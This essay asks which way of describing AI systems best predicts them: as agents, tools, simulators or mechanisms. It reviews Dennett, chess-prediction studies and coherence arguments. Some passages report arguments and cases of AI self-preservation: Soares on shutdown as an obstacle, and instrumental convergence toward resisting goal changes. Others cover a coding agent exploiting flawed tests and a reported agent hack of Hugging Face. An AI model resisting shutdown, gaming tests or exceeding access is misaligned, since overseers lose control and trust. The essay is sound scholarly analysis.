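# Does treating powerful AI systems as goal-directed agents predict them better than other descriptions?

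## Predicting an AI system by its goals, and the alternatives

People who describe the same AI system differently often expect different things of it. Writers who worry about catastrophe from AI tend to describe AI systems as agents, which have goals and take actions that serve them. Companies that sell AI products more often describe them as tools. Some researchers think of a chatbot as a simulator, a program that works out what a character would plausibly say next. Others prefer to set aside all three descriptions and base their predictions on how the system works internally and how it was trained. Which of these approaches predicts best is a separate question from whether any AI system has a mind.

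There are several ways to predict a chess program's next move. Someone with unlimited patience could trace the electrical signals through its circuits. A programmer who knows the code could follow the instructions step by step. If the program learned from records of human games, the move that people usually play in that position is a good guess. An opponent who knows none of this can look for the move that would most help the program win.

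### Physics, design and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess computer to distinguish three strategies of prediction, which he called stances. In the physical stance, one predicts from the object's actual state and the laws of nature. This works in principle for anything, but people mostly use it for breakdowns, such as a flooded computer. In the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes that every part works as designed. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, one also assumes that the design is good, and so predicts that the machine will do whatever is most rational given its goals, constraints and information.

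Dennett thought that only this last strategy could work against the best chess programs of 1971, which were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the code. He also described how it can fail. The predictor may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, or the goals may not single out one best move. The machine may have a flaw that reasoning about its goals would not reveal, or the predictor may be worse than the machine at finding the best move. The last of these problems matters more now than it did then, but it only partly limits prediction. A mediocre player cannot say which move a modern chess program will make, but can say with near certainty who will win.

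None of this requires a chess computer to have real beliefs and desires. Dennett argued in 1971 that the predictions are the same whether one speaks of the computer's beliefs or its store of information. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and argued that having beliefs consists only in being reliably predictable in this way. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make the weaker claim that the intentional stance is a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. The weaker claim is enough for comparing predictions.

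Three of Dennett's examples show when it is useful to describe a system by its goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares them by how much one has to say to describe each system mechanically or by its goal. Newton's laws directly give the parabola that a falling stone follows, while "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the shape of the path unexplained. For a game-playing computer, the goal description is much shorter. The paper's example is a network that is part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. Describing a system by its goal therefore does not presuppose that it plans anything internally. The thermostat is a borderline case because its two descriptions are about equally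 simple: the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". Orseau and colleagues build a formal measure of agency from such comparisons.

In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines how a thermostat might stop being a borderline case of a goal-directed system. He gives it an eye that can spot shivering people and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. It can also choose the fuel, find the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Describing the device by rules now takes a very long list, but its goal can be stated as briefly as before. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, makes a related point about an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. These behaviours share a goal, but a physiological account is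 unlikely to find anything that they all share and that other behaviours lack. An ordinary thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so a description of its wiring already covers everything that its goal would group together.

### Four frames

Dennett's scheme needs some adjustment to fit current AI. His design stance covers both knowing what a thing is for and knowing how it works. Developers can know the first about a neural network without knowing the second, because they know what they want it to do but nobody wrote the rules it follows. Dennett's list also leaves out imitation. Adjusting for both points gives four frames, or ways of describing a system in order to predict it.

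| Frame | What the predictor asks | Applied to a chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which action would best serve the system's goals, given what it has information about? | The move that does most to win |
| Tool | What did people build the system to do, and what are they using it for? | A legal move at the strength the user selected, when the user asks for one |
| Simulator | How would this text, and the characters in it, plausibly continue? | The move that players like those in the training records would make |
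| Mechanistic | What follows from the system's internal workings, its input-output regularities or its training, with no mention of goals? | The move that the code or the network computes |

Strictly, the simulator frame applies to language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A chess network that imitates human games is closely related.

The frames are compatible. Dennett noted that the same person can treat a chess computer as a rational opponent while playing it, as a design while improving it and as a physical object while repairing it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels to AI: what problem a system solves, what procedure it uses, and how that procedure is physically carried out. A single chess program can be described at every level. Freire and colleagues combine the agent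 and tool frames in the term "agentic tool", which they define as a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. When a language model continues a story about a swindler, one can treat the model as a simulator and the swindler as an agent.

So the frames can be tested against each other only where their predictions differ. Suppose a network has learned to imitate club chess players, and it meets a position with a winning queen sacrifice that club players nearly always miss. The agent frame, with winning as the goal, predicts the sacrifice, while the simulator frame predicts a quieter move. All the frames may also predict badly. The forum post *Making the “stance” explicit* notes that none of Dennett's stances explains the patterns of large bird flocks particularly well, and suggests that some AI behaviour may be similarly hard to explain.

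### What it means to predict better

It is very easy to find a goal that fits something's behaviour after the fact. Dennett's example is a lectern. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put. This doesn't justify treating the lectern as an agent, because everybody already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to match. A prediction therefore counts for more if someone made it in advance and if it would not have been obvious without assuming a goal.

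The simplest measure of success is accuracy on familiar inputs. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured it on moves by human players on the website Lichess. Stockfish, then the world champion among chess programs, searches for the strongest move, and its choice matched the human's 33–41% of the time. Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, reached 46%. Maia, a network that learned from human games to predict the next human move, scored between 46% and 53%, and looking ahead made its predictions worse. The players presumably wanted to win, but predicting what people usually play was more accurate than predicting the moves that would win. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still took Maia's approach as the state of the art to beat.

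The same data can be used to test how well chess programs predict one another's moves. Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep (counting each side's moves separately), agreed with the Maia networks on 42–46% of positions. A strong version of Leela, whose network design is similar to Maia's, agreed with them on 57–63%. Maia networks from different skill levels agreed with one another on 65–79%, so the best predictor of a Maia network, which imitates human players, was another Maia network. But Stockfish and the strong Leela, both built to win, agreed with each other on only 47% of positions.

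That last figure illustrates how limited predictions from a correct goal can be. Many positions have several good moves, and knowing the goal is not enough to predict which one will be played. Dennett claimed only that the intentional stance cuts the many legal moves in chess to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. He said much the same of people, noting that one cannot predict a stock trader's exact orders but may be confident that the trader will not buy utilities today. Accuracy depends on how specific the prediction must be, and treating a system as an agent tends to look better when less detail is required.

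Accuracy in new situations is a harder test, and probably the more important one for AI safety, since nobody can try out every situation in advance. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game, and how social science experiments turned out. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions scored 0.8 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. To test accuracy in new situations, they fitted the method on two areas and tested it on the third, or fitted it on two ways of posing a decision and tested it on another. Predictions for the most capable models stayed highly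 accurate, while those for weaker models got much worse.

This is good evidence for the half of the agent frame that concerns beliefs. Smolin and Wilder did not infer goals, and they studied one-off choices, not long tasks. An inferred belief also may not stay accurate for long. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the beliefs of language models depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Consistent with this, when Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the models' probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce.

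Two more measures are how far ahead a prediction reaches and how much information and computation it needs. Dennett illustrated both with a contest between an ordinary human and a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way. Running a copy of an AI system and watching what it does is an easier version of the Martian's method. It is accurate, but only covers the inputs that somebody thought to try.

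A frame can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. For a strong chess program, the agent frame predicts the winner of the game with almost no effort but is unreliable at predicting the next move. A full mechanistic description would predict the next move exactly, but it would require more calculation than any human could do by hand.

### How training shapes a language model

Today's chatbots and AI agents go through several kinds of training, and each makes a different frame look natural.

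A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Its developers train a neural network on an enormous amount of writing, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word or part of a word that came next. Given the opening of a document, the model continues it. The training text comes from people with many different aims, and the opening determines which kind of writer the continuation resembles. The simulator frame fits base models easily because this training does not reward the model for bringing about a result in the world.

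Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a task-performing agent. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, then adjust it towards answers that human or automated judges rate more highly. Most users only use post-trained models. On one account, the persona selection model, post-training mainly selects and refines a character that the base model could already produce.

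Reinforcement learning, now used in much post-training, trains a system by its results. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. This produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. Leela learned chess this way, starting from random moves. With language models, developers might reward computer code that passes its tests. A network that imitates grandmasters should also reproduce their mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces whatever wins, whether or not a human would have thought of it. This is some reason to describe the trained system as a goal-directed agent, but it is not conclusive, because a system can pick up habits that earned rewards in training without pursuing the same result when circumstances change.

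### What designers intend and what they get

An AI system may turn out to be something other than the tool, text predictor, or agent with a stated goal that its designers intended. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) points out that GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI language model, "was never intended to play chess" but can play it. Someone who predicted the model's behavior only from its intended function would have missed this ability.

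Chess websites limit how far the program Stockfish can search so that ordinary people have a chance against it. This brings its strength down to theirs, but it still does not play the moves they would. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every limited version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players'.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* recommends reasoning from the training objective to the behaviour, because people understand the objective well and the resulting system much less well. This is a sensible starting point, but the chess cases show why it is not enough. The same caution applies when developers give an AI agent a written goal. They know what they wrote, but they have to observe the system in use to find out whether that goal predicts what it does.

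## The case for the agent frame

Knowing that Stockfish plays to win is enough to predict that it will beat a club player, though not which moves it will make. People who favour the agent frame for AI in general think the same holds for any system that reliably achieves difficult outcomes. When the system is better than people at finding the steps, the outcome may be all that anyone can predict.

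Knowing a system's goal helps prediction most when its circumstances change but its goal stays the same. In ordinary games, Stockfish's record of wins is enough to bet on it, even if we don't know its goal. But that record doesn't cover games where it starts without a knight or from an arrangement of pieces that has never come up before. If we know that it plays for checkmate, we can still predict that it will try for checkmate in those games, and that it will succeed against a weak enough opponent.

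### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares (2023) extended this reasoning from chess to long projects in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. He points out that a program that wins however its opponent moves steers the board into checkmate from many positions. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that a system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle.

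This definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the system. Soares illustrates it with an example he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goal.

Long projects in the real world bring many surprises. A system that switched to a different target after each setback would never finish a large piece of engineering, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares thinks this is nearly a tautology. He was replying to people who worried less because language models showed little sign of wanting anything. He answered that the models of 2023 were also bad at long projects, and that as models got better at them, they would also show more signs of wanting things.

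Soares defines wanting as reaching targets despite obstacles, so systems that do this want things by definition. The disagreement is over how far that wanting extends across situations. One critic imagined asking a language model how to reach a target given the latest obstacle, and connecting its answers to machinery that carries them out. The combined system wants the target by Soares's definition, but it would pursue a different one if someone changed the question. A defender replied that this still counts as wanting, and that whether people can control what a system wants is a separate matter. Another critic predicted that AI would write novels with foreshadowing without having any goal that carried over from one situation to the next. A writer can produce foreshadowing by deciding on the ending first, making a note of it and then planting the hints.

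The agent frame has a modest version, in which a system pursues a goal for the length of a task, and a bolder one, in which it has goals of its own that outlast the task. Success at long tasks is good evidence for the modest version but much weaker evidence for the bolder one.

Soares holds the bolder view. He argues that a system may end up with a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but people came to want good meals and the admiration of their friends, and they later invented birth control. He expects an AI's real target to be "a tangled web of correlates" of the intended one. He also argues that a system good at removing obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. A later review of his post accepted the link between long tasks and wanting but denied that disaster has to follow,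 because an AI might also want, for instance, to act with integrity, and this could outweigh its wish to finish the job.

If Soares is right about the tangled web, the agent frame is harder to use. People know that Stockfish's target is checkmate because they chose it. But when a system's target differs from the intended one in unknown ways, a predictor may know that the system will push hard toward some outcome without knowing which one.

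### Subgoals that most goals share

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people can predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing its goal. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to win an election can both use more money, and neither is likely to succeed if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. Agents with very different goals are therefore likely to acquire resources, protect themselves and resist changes to their goals. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is probably the agent frame's boldest prediction.

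The prediction covers only goals that extra money or power would help achieve, which includes ambitious goals but may not include small ones such as tidying a room by noon. An agent whose main goal is to stay under human control has a reason not to seize power.

The agent must also be able to consider the relevant actions. Stockfish would play better with more memory, but it does not shut down other programs to free some up, because its search covers only chess moves. A system that learns by trial and error may be less limited. In one well-known case, an evolutionary algorithm for noughts and crosses produced a board so large that competing programs crashed trying to handle it. Predicting what a system will do from its goal therefore requires some knowledge of the actions available to it, which developers do not always have.

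### What a capable agent must know about the world

The agent frame also relies on what information a system has. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical proof that any system able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. The agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other. A goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simpler goals, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth, *n*. Goals can also be combined as alternatives, so that achieving any one is enough. The agent receives its goal from outside, and its policy gives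 an action for every goal and every history so far.

The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is a failure rate. Its choices then determine an estimate of the probability *P* of each possible transition in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

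Suppose an action works half of the time. An observer can estimate this probability to within 0.1 from the choices of a flawless agent that can handle goals of depth 51, and to within 0.05 if the agent can handle depth 201. An agent that succeeds more often, or at longer chains of goals, must have a more accurate model of the world.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. For example, a robot has to push a door 100 times, and the door sometimes sticks. With its first action, the robot must choose whether to succeed if the door opens at most *r* times or if it opens more than *r* times. A competent robot will choose "more than *r*" when *r* is small and "at most *r*" when *r* is large. If it switches when *r* is about 70, its policy contains the information that the door opens about 70% of the time, even if nobody wrote that number into it.

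The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the state right after its next action need not have learned these probabilities, because it has to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and agents that act partly at random. The theorem covers an agent that randomises only if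 it reaches each goal more than half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices reveal the environment less precisely.

This supports predicting what capable systems will do from what they have information about, but it does not show that they have goals of their own. In the theorem, someone else supplies the goals, and an agent that meets the conditions would pursue any of them on request, as a very good tool should. The proof also does not show that the agent uses its model of the world to plan.

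Inferring a goal from behaviour is a different problem. Richens and colleagues note that even an observer who knows exactly how the environment works must know the best behaviour in several environments to fully determine a goal. Behaviour in one setting usually fits many goals, and the long debate about coherence depends on how many.

### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

A more ambitious argument, based on expected utility theory, is that any sufficiently capable system must look like an agent with a goal. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

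AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a simple example of what can happen to someone who does not choose in this way. Suppose you prefer an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and would pay a little for each improvement. You start with an apple. You pay to swap it for a quince, pay again to swap the quince for a pear, and pay a third time to get an apple back. You now have what you started with and less money. Economists and philosophers would call this a dominated strategy, because you could have kept the apple, which would have been better in one respect and worse in none.

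Yudkowsky and others generalised from cases like this. They argue that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies if it cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. A highly capable AI would not throw away things it values, or at least people would not catch it doing so, because it would notice any mistake that they could. They conclude that people should expect a superintelligent AI to look like an expected utility maximiser. Many writers add that such a maximiser is dangerous if its utility function is even slightly wrong.

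The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected that the conclusion is empty because any system perfectly maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the complete history of what the system does and 0 to every other history. Shah's own version assigns utility one step at a time. *U*(*h*, *a*) is 1 if the system would take action *a* after *h*, everything that has happened so far, and 0 if it would not.

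A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser by this standard, and so is a program that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Nobody can trick either into a loss, because it is hard to say what would count as a loss for them.

This works because a history can include anything. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to come home. They have behaved like the fruit trader if they care only about where they are, but not if they wanted the trip itself. Once preferences can be about whole histories, any apparently circular behaviour can be excused in the same way.

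The twitching robot's utility function has the same fault as the desires Dennett attributed to his lectern. It fits because somebody copied the behaviour into it, so it cannot predict the next twitch.

Shah's point was that intelligence alone does not imply goals. Shah was not arguing that AI systems will lack goals, and agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, but concluding that they will have goals requires facts about what people build and how. Omohundro's argument for shared subgoals does not support that conclusion, because it starts by defining an AI as a system that has goals. The claim that a slightly wrong utility function is dangerous depends on the same assumption. A utility function that wrongly gives a 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe is slightly wrong, but it does not lead to catastrophe.

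### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Coherence also concerns how behaviour fits the preferences that produce it, so inventing a utility function that fits a system's behaviour does not show that the system is coherent.

Grace imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for no more than the first offer would have given for $5. Although an onlooker could suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence, it is defeating its own preferences if it is really driven by preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time. In that case, both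 the program and its developers have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

Grace expects that the repaired program would still pursue memberships and money, but more consistently. It is unlikely to adopt that exact sequence of purchases as its goal. Systems with conflicting preferences also waste effort undoing their own work, like a company that keeps rotating between three chief executives with different plans. So Grace guesses that such repairs would make systems more goal-directed on average.

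Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that humans still choose inconsistently after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts adds that a system will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and if the likely losses are large enough to justify the change. It could even conclude instead that losing money must be good, since each trade was good.

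Shah accepted much of this. In the discussion of Grace's post, the two largely agreed that coherence might turn a system with weak goals into one with strong goals. The earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all, remained unsupported. Shah thought it questionable at best to describe GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as caring about things.

Training may supply the step missing from the coherence argument. A commenter on Shah's post argued in 2026 that reinforcement learning, when it grades later outcomes, weeds out policies that run in circles, including any that supposedly prefer to. As evidence, the commenter cited a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, the subject of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Another commenter answered that this is a perfectly good argument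 but a different one, because it derives a concern with outcomes from the way people train AI, not from the coherence theorems. That seems right, so the question is one for experiments on trained systems.

### Simple goals and changed circumstances

A second way to answer Shah is to restrict which utility functions count. The one that fits the twitching robot has to encode every twitch. A program that predicts the robot by printing "twitch" over and over would be far shorter than one that models the whole world and works out which twitch would lead to the favoured history. Orseau and colleagues pointed out that the opposite is true of game-playing programs, where the description that includes a goal is the shorter one. On this view, a system is goal-directed when supposing that it has a goal is the most efficient way to predict it.

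Shah agreed that simple utility functions tend to go with goal-directed behaviour, but saw a problem with defining goal-directedness by whatever works best for the person predicting. Many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by treating them as if they wanted things. This mostly reflects how little those people know about laptops, and it is no reason to fear that laptops will take over the world. The best predictor somebody has can still be a poor one, so a goal should count in favour of the agent frame only if it gives accurate predictions in new situations.

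The trivial construction is also a weaker objection when one knows what a system would do in other circumstances. One of Shah's critics cited *E. coli*, a bacterium that must use limited resources efficiently as it searches for food. Applying the coherence theorems to those resources yields predictions about its behaviour that experiments could prove wrong. Shah conceded that describing a system as a utility maximiser is not empty if one knows its counterfactual behaviour. But the abstract argument about superintelligence starts only from the assumption that the system is intelligent, without any knowledge of its counterfactual behaviour.

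Shah's formula, however, assigns a value to every possible history, including those that never happen, so it fits a full list of counterfactual responses as easily as it fits actual behavior. But counterfactuals can refute a claim about outcomes. For example, one can test the claim that a bacterium swims to reach sugar by moving the sugar and seeing where the bacterium goes.

Even a preference about outcomes can merely restate behaviour if the outcomes are detailed enough. One participant in the debate considered the rule "never use your little finger", which concerns actions rather than outcomes. Someone with complete knowledge of physics and unlimited computing power could rewrite it as an inscrutably complicated preference about the state of the world on 1 January 2050. So a goal must concern outcomes and also be simple enough to state without listing the behaviour itself.

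### Whether utility is the right concept

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, concluded in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was broadly right. He later objected to Grace's reply, arguing that nobody has explained what it would mean for a real system to maximise expected utility. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but she suggests that these are a tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a description of behaviour.

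Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would neglect cells, tissues and everything else that makes a liver work. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant in the discussion, replied that a sound system of health points would be a great advance for deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that it would be useful for that.

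Both could be right about prediction. A health score might predict which patients will survive the week without showing which organ will fail first. Similarly, a utility function might predict the outcomes an AI system brings about but predict poorly what happens when its developers retrain it.

Ngo breaks goal-directedness down into several abilities that come in degrees, such as making long plans, judging plans by their consequences and adapting them when circumstances change. Navigation software that reroutes drivers around traffic has these abilities to a small degree, and a calculator probably has none of them. Ngo doubts that they come automatically with intelligence and expects them to develop only where training selects for them.

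In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the argument's first step. Thornley found that none of the theorems cited in its support states that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. It does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do identify agents that will accept bets they are certain to lose on, but these arguments constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Although the complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, it assumes two of the four conditions.

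Thornley focuses on completeness, which requires that an agent comparing any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Many people could not rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. It probably wouldn't, so their preferences are incomplete.

An agent with such a gap can avoid exploitation by following a rule that Thornley proposes, which is never to choose something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar, swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. You have lost a dollar for nothing, although your preferences allowed both swaps. But they did not require the second swap, and the rule forbids it because you had already turned down the egg and a dollar. An agent that follows this rule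 is safe from every trap of this type, even though it cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

Such an agent would be harder to predict from its preferences than a utility maximiser. It might well trade the album for the egg if it had only ever owned the album, but it would refuse if it had given up the egg and a dollar to get the album. No fixed ranking of eggs, albums and dollars fits these choices, so a predictor would also have to know what the agent had been offered before.

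Critics replied that Thornley's rule is just a more complicated version of coherence, and that AI systems trained by modern methods will probably have coherent preferences in most of the ways that matter. They may be right, but their claim about trained systems is a forecast, not a theorem. Researchers can test it by measuring how consistent AI systems' choices are, and a later section describes work that has done this with language models.

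### What the agent frame must add

The claim that a system maximises expected utility is, on its own, compatible with any behaviour. To make a prediction that could fail, someone using the agent frame has to name a fairly simple goal, defined by outcomes, before seeing the behaviour. They also have to specify what information the system has, which actions it can take and roughly how capable it is. Otherwise, if the system misses the goal, they can always say that it tried and fell short.

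Suppose an AI agent is asked to write a program that passes a set of tests, and it succeeds. We would expect this if its goal were to pass the tests, if its goal were to produce a working program, or if it had merely picked up the habits of good programmers. Now suppose a software library it relied on is removed. If the agent wants to pass the tests and can write a replacement, the agent frame predicts that it will do so or find another route, and not simply give up. Suppose next that the tests have a flaw that lets a broken program pass, and that the agent has come across it. If exploiting the flaw is easier than writing a working program, an agent that only wants to pass will exploit it, while one that wants a working program will not.

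## The tool frame, and whether tools turn into agents

Someone who thinks of a coding agent as a tool would first ask what the company sells it for, which files and websites it can reach, and who reviews its code before anyone uses it. If the tool view is right, the answers predict most of what the agent will do, and nobody needs to settle whether it is trying to write a working program or only to pass the tests.

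### Displaying an answer or acting on it

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012) is the best-known early statement of the tool view. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents (a reader reposted this part for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*). Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program has no goal that would be served by tricking the driver into accepting its first suggestion.

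In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. In most software, programmers can choose which second step to write, so Karnofsky thought a tool should be the "default picture" of how very advanced AI would work.

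One objection was that a tool needs data to score its options, and collecting data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool could work with the data it has and, if more would help, explain what to collect and why. Once people had seen that this worked, they could let it collect some kinds of data unsupervised.

Another reader objected with a joke in which someone asks the tool for peace on earth and it displays its plan as "press Enter for achieving peace". Two years later, only crickets are left. A short summary of a complicated plan can leave out the one consequence people would have cared about, and users who have come to trust a tool will check its summaries less. This is a good objection to the claim that tools are safe, but a weaker one to using the tool frame for prediction, because the program in the joke does exactly what a tool should do.

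Karnofsky later gave the distinction less weight. He had guessed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying about AI systems with the wrong goals, and that the tool–agent distinction might be one of them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he gave up this guess after getting to know the field. He had changed his mind about the experts' reasons, so this leaves open whether advanced AI will work as a tool.

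### Many bounded services

Karnofsky's tool is a single program. Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very advanced AI could instead consist of many services, each performing a task such as translating a text or designing a part. One service would develop new ones. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, and agents would be one kind of product among others.

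Drexler thinks people expect AI systems to be agents because every intelligent thing they have met came from biological evolution. An animal must keep itself alive, act in the world and learn from its own experience, but an AI system doesn't need to do any of these. Developers can start a copy when they have a job for it, delete it afterwards, and train its successor on data from thousands of other copies. They keep the designs that do the job well, and a design can do the job well without any tendency to preserve itself.

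Drexler's *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, calls the result "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. The essay compares AI systems to domestic animals, because developers select them for being useful and pleasing to people, much as breeders selected cattle for docility and milk. Drexler therefore expects harm to come mostly from systems that are too good at giving people what they seem to want, such as social media feeds that hold users' attention and leave them addicted or polarised.

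One of Drexler's predictions from 2019 has held up poorly. He argued that abilities unrelated to a system's task take resources to maintain, so developers who want efficiency will remove them. An efficient translation system, in his view, would never plan a route for a vehicle. But today's language models translate, plan journeys and write software with the same network. In his argument about optimising for a single task, Drexler did not anticipate that developers would find it worthwhile to train one general system and direct it with instructions.

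This changes what counts as evidence under the tool frame. Nearly everything a satellite navigation device can do can be inferred from the purpose it was built for. Very little can be inferred that way about a general language model, so anyone predicting its behavior has to look at what the current user has asked for and what the surrounding software permits.

### Institutions and interfaces

In a 2025 essay, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, and as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. They doubted that an AI that badly misunderstood its goal would get the chance to cause a catastrophe, because organisations would first expect it to work reliably on less important jobs.

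Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of the same work, distinguishes AI methods and capabilities from the products built on them, and both from the slower process of people adopting the products and adapting to them. For example, a language model is a capability, and a code editor that uses one is a product. Narayanan argues that testing the model does not show whether the product is useful.

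The tool frame predicts that the same language model will behave very differently in an editor that only displays suggestions than in a program that can run commands on a company's servers. It also predicts that changing the permissions or the review process will change what happens, even if the model stays the same, and that activity will end when the task does. The last prediction differs most clearly from the stronger version of the agent frame, in which a system has goals that outlast the task.

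According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor have since helped write a paper on evaluating AI agents, and they suggest that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. For example, two agents could each complete 80% of their attempts at a set of tasks. One always succeeds at the same 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other has an 80% chance at every task on every attempt. Over three attempts at each task, the first agent succeeds every time on 80% of the tasks, but the second does so on only about 51% (0.8³). A company could give the first agent a fixed list of jobs, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

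Unreliability also makes an agent harder to predict from its goal, because we can know what it is trying to do without knowing whether it will succeed. But an unreliable agent with broad permissions can still do damage. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, mentioned above, lasted several days, so those agents evidently had enough access to cause serious trouble. This is evidence against relying on institutions to withhold access until a system has been shown to be reliable.

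### The case that agents will outcompete tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that people would not stick with tools even if tools were safer, because agents are worth more money and letting a system make more choices tends to make it more capable. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for these two pressures on the people who build and buy AI.

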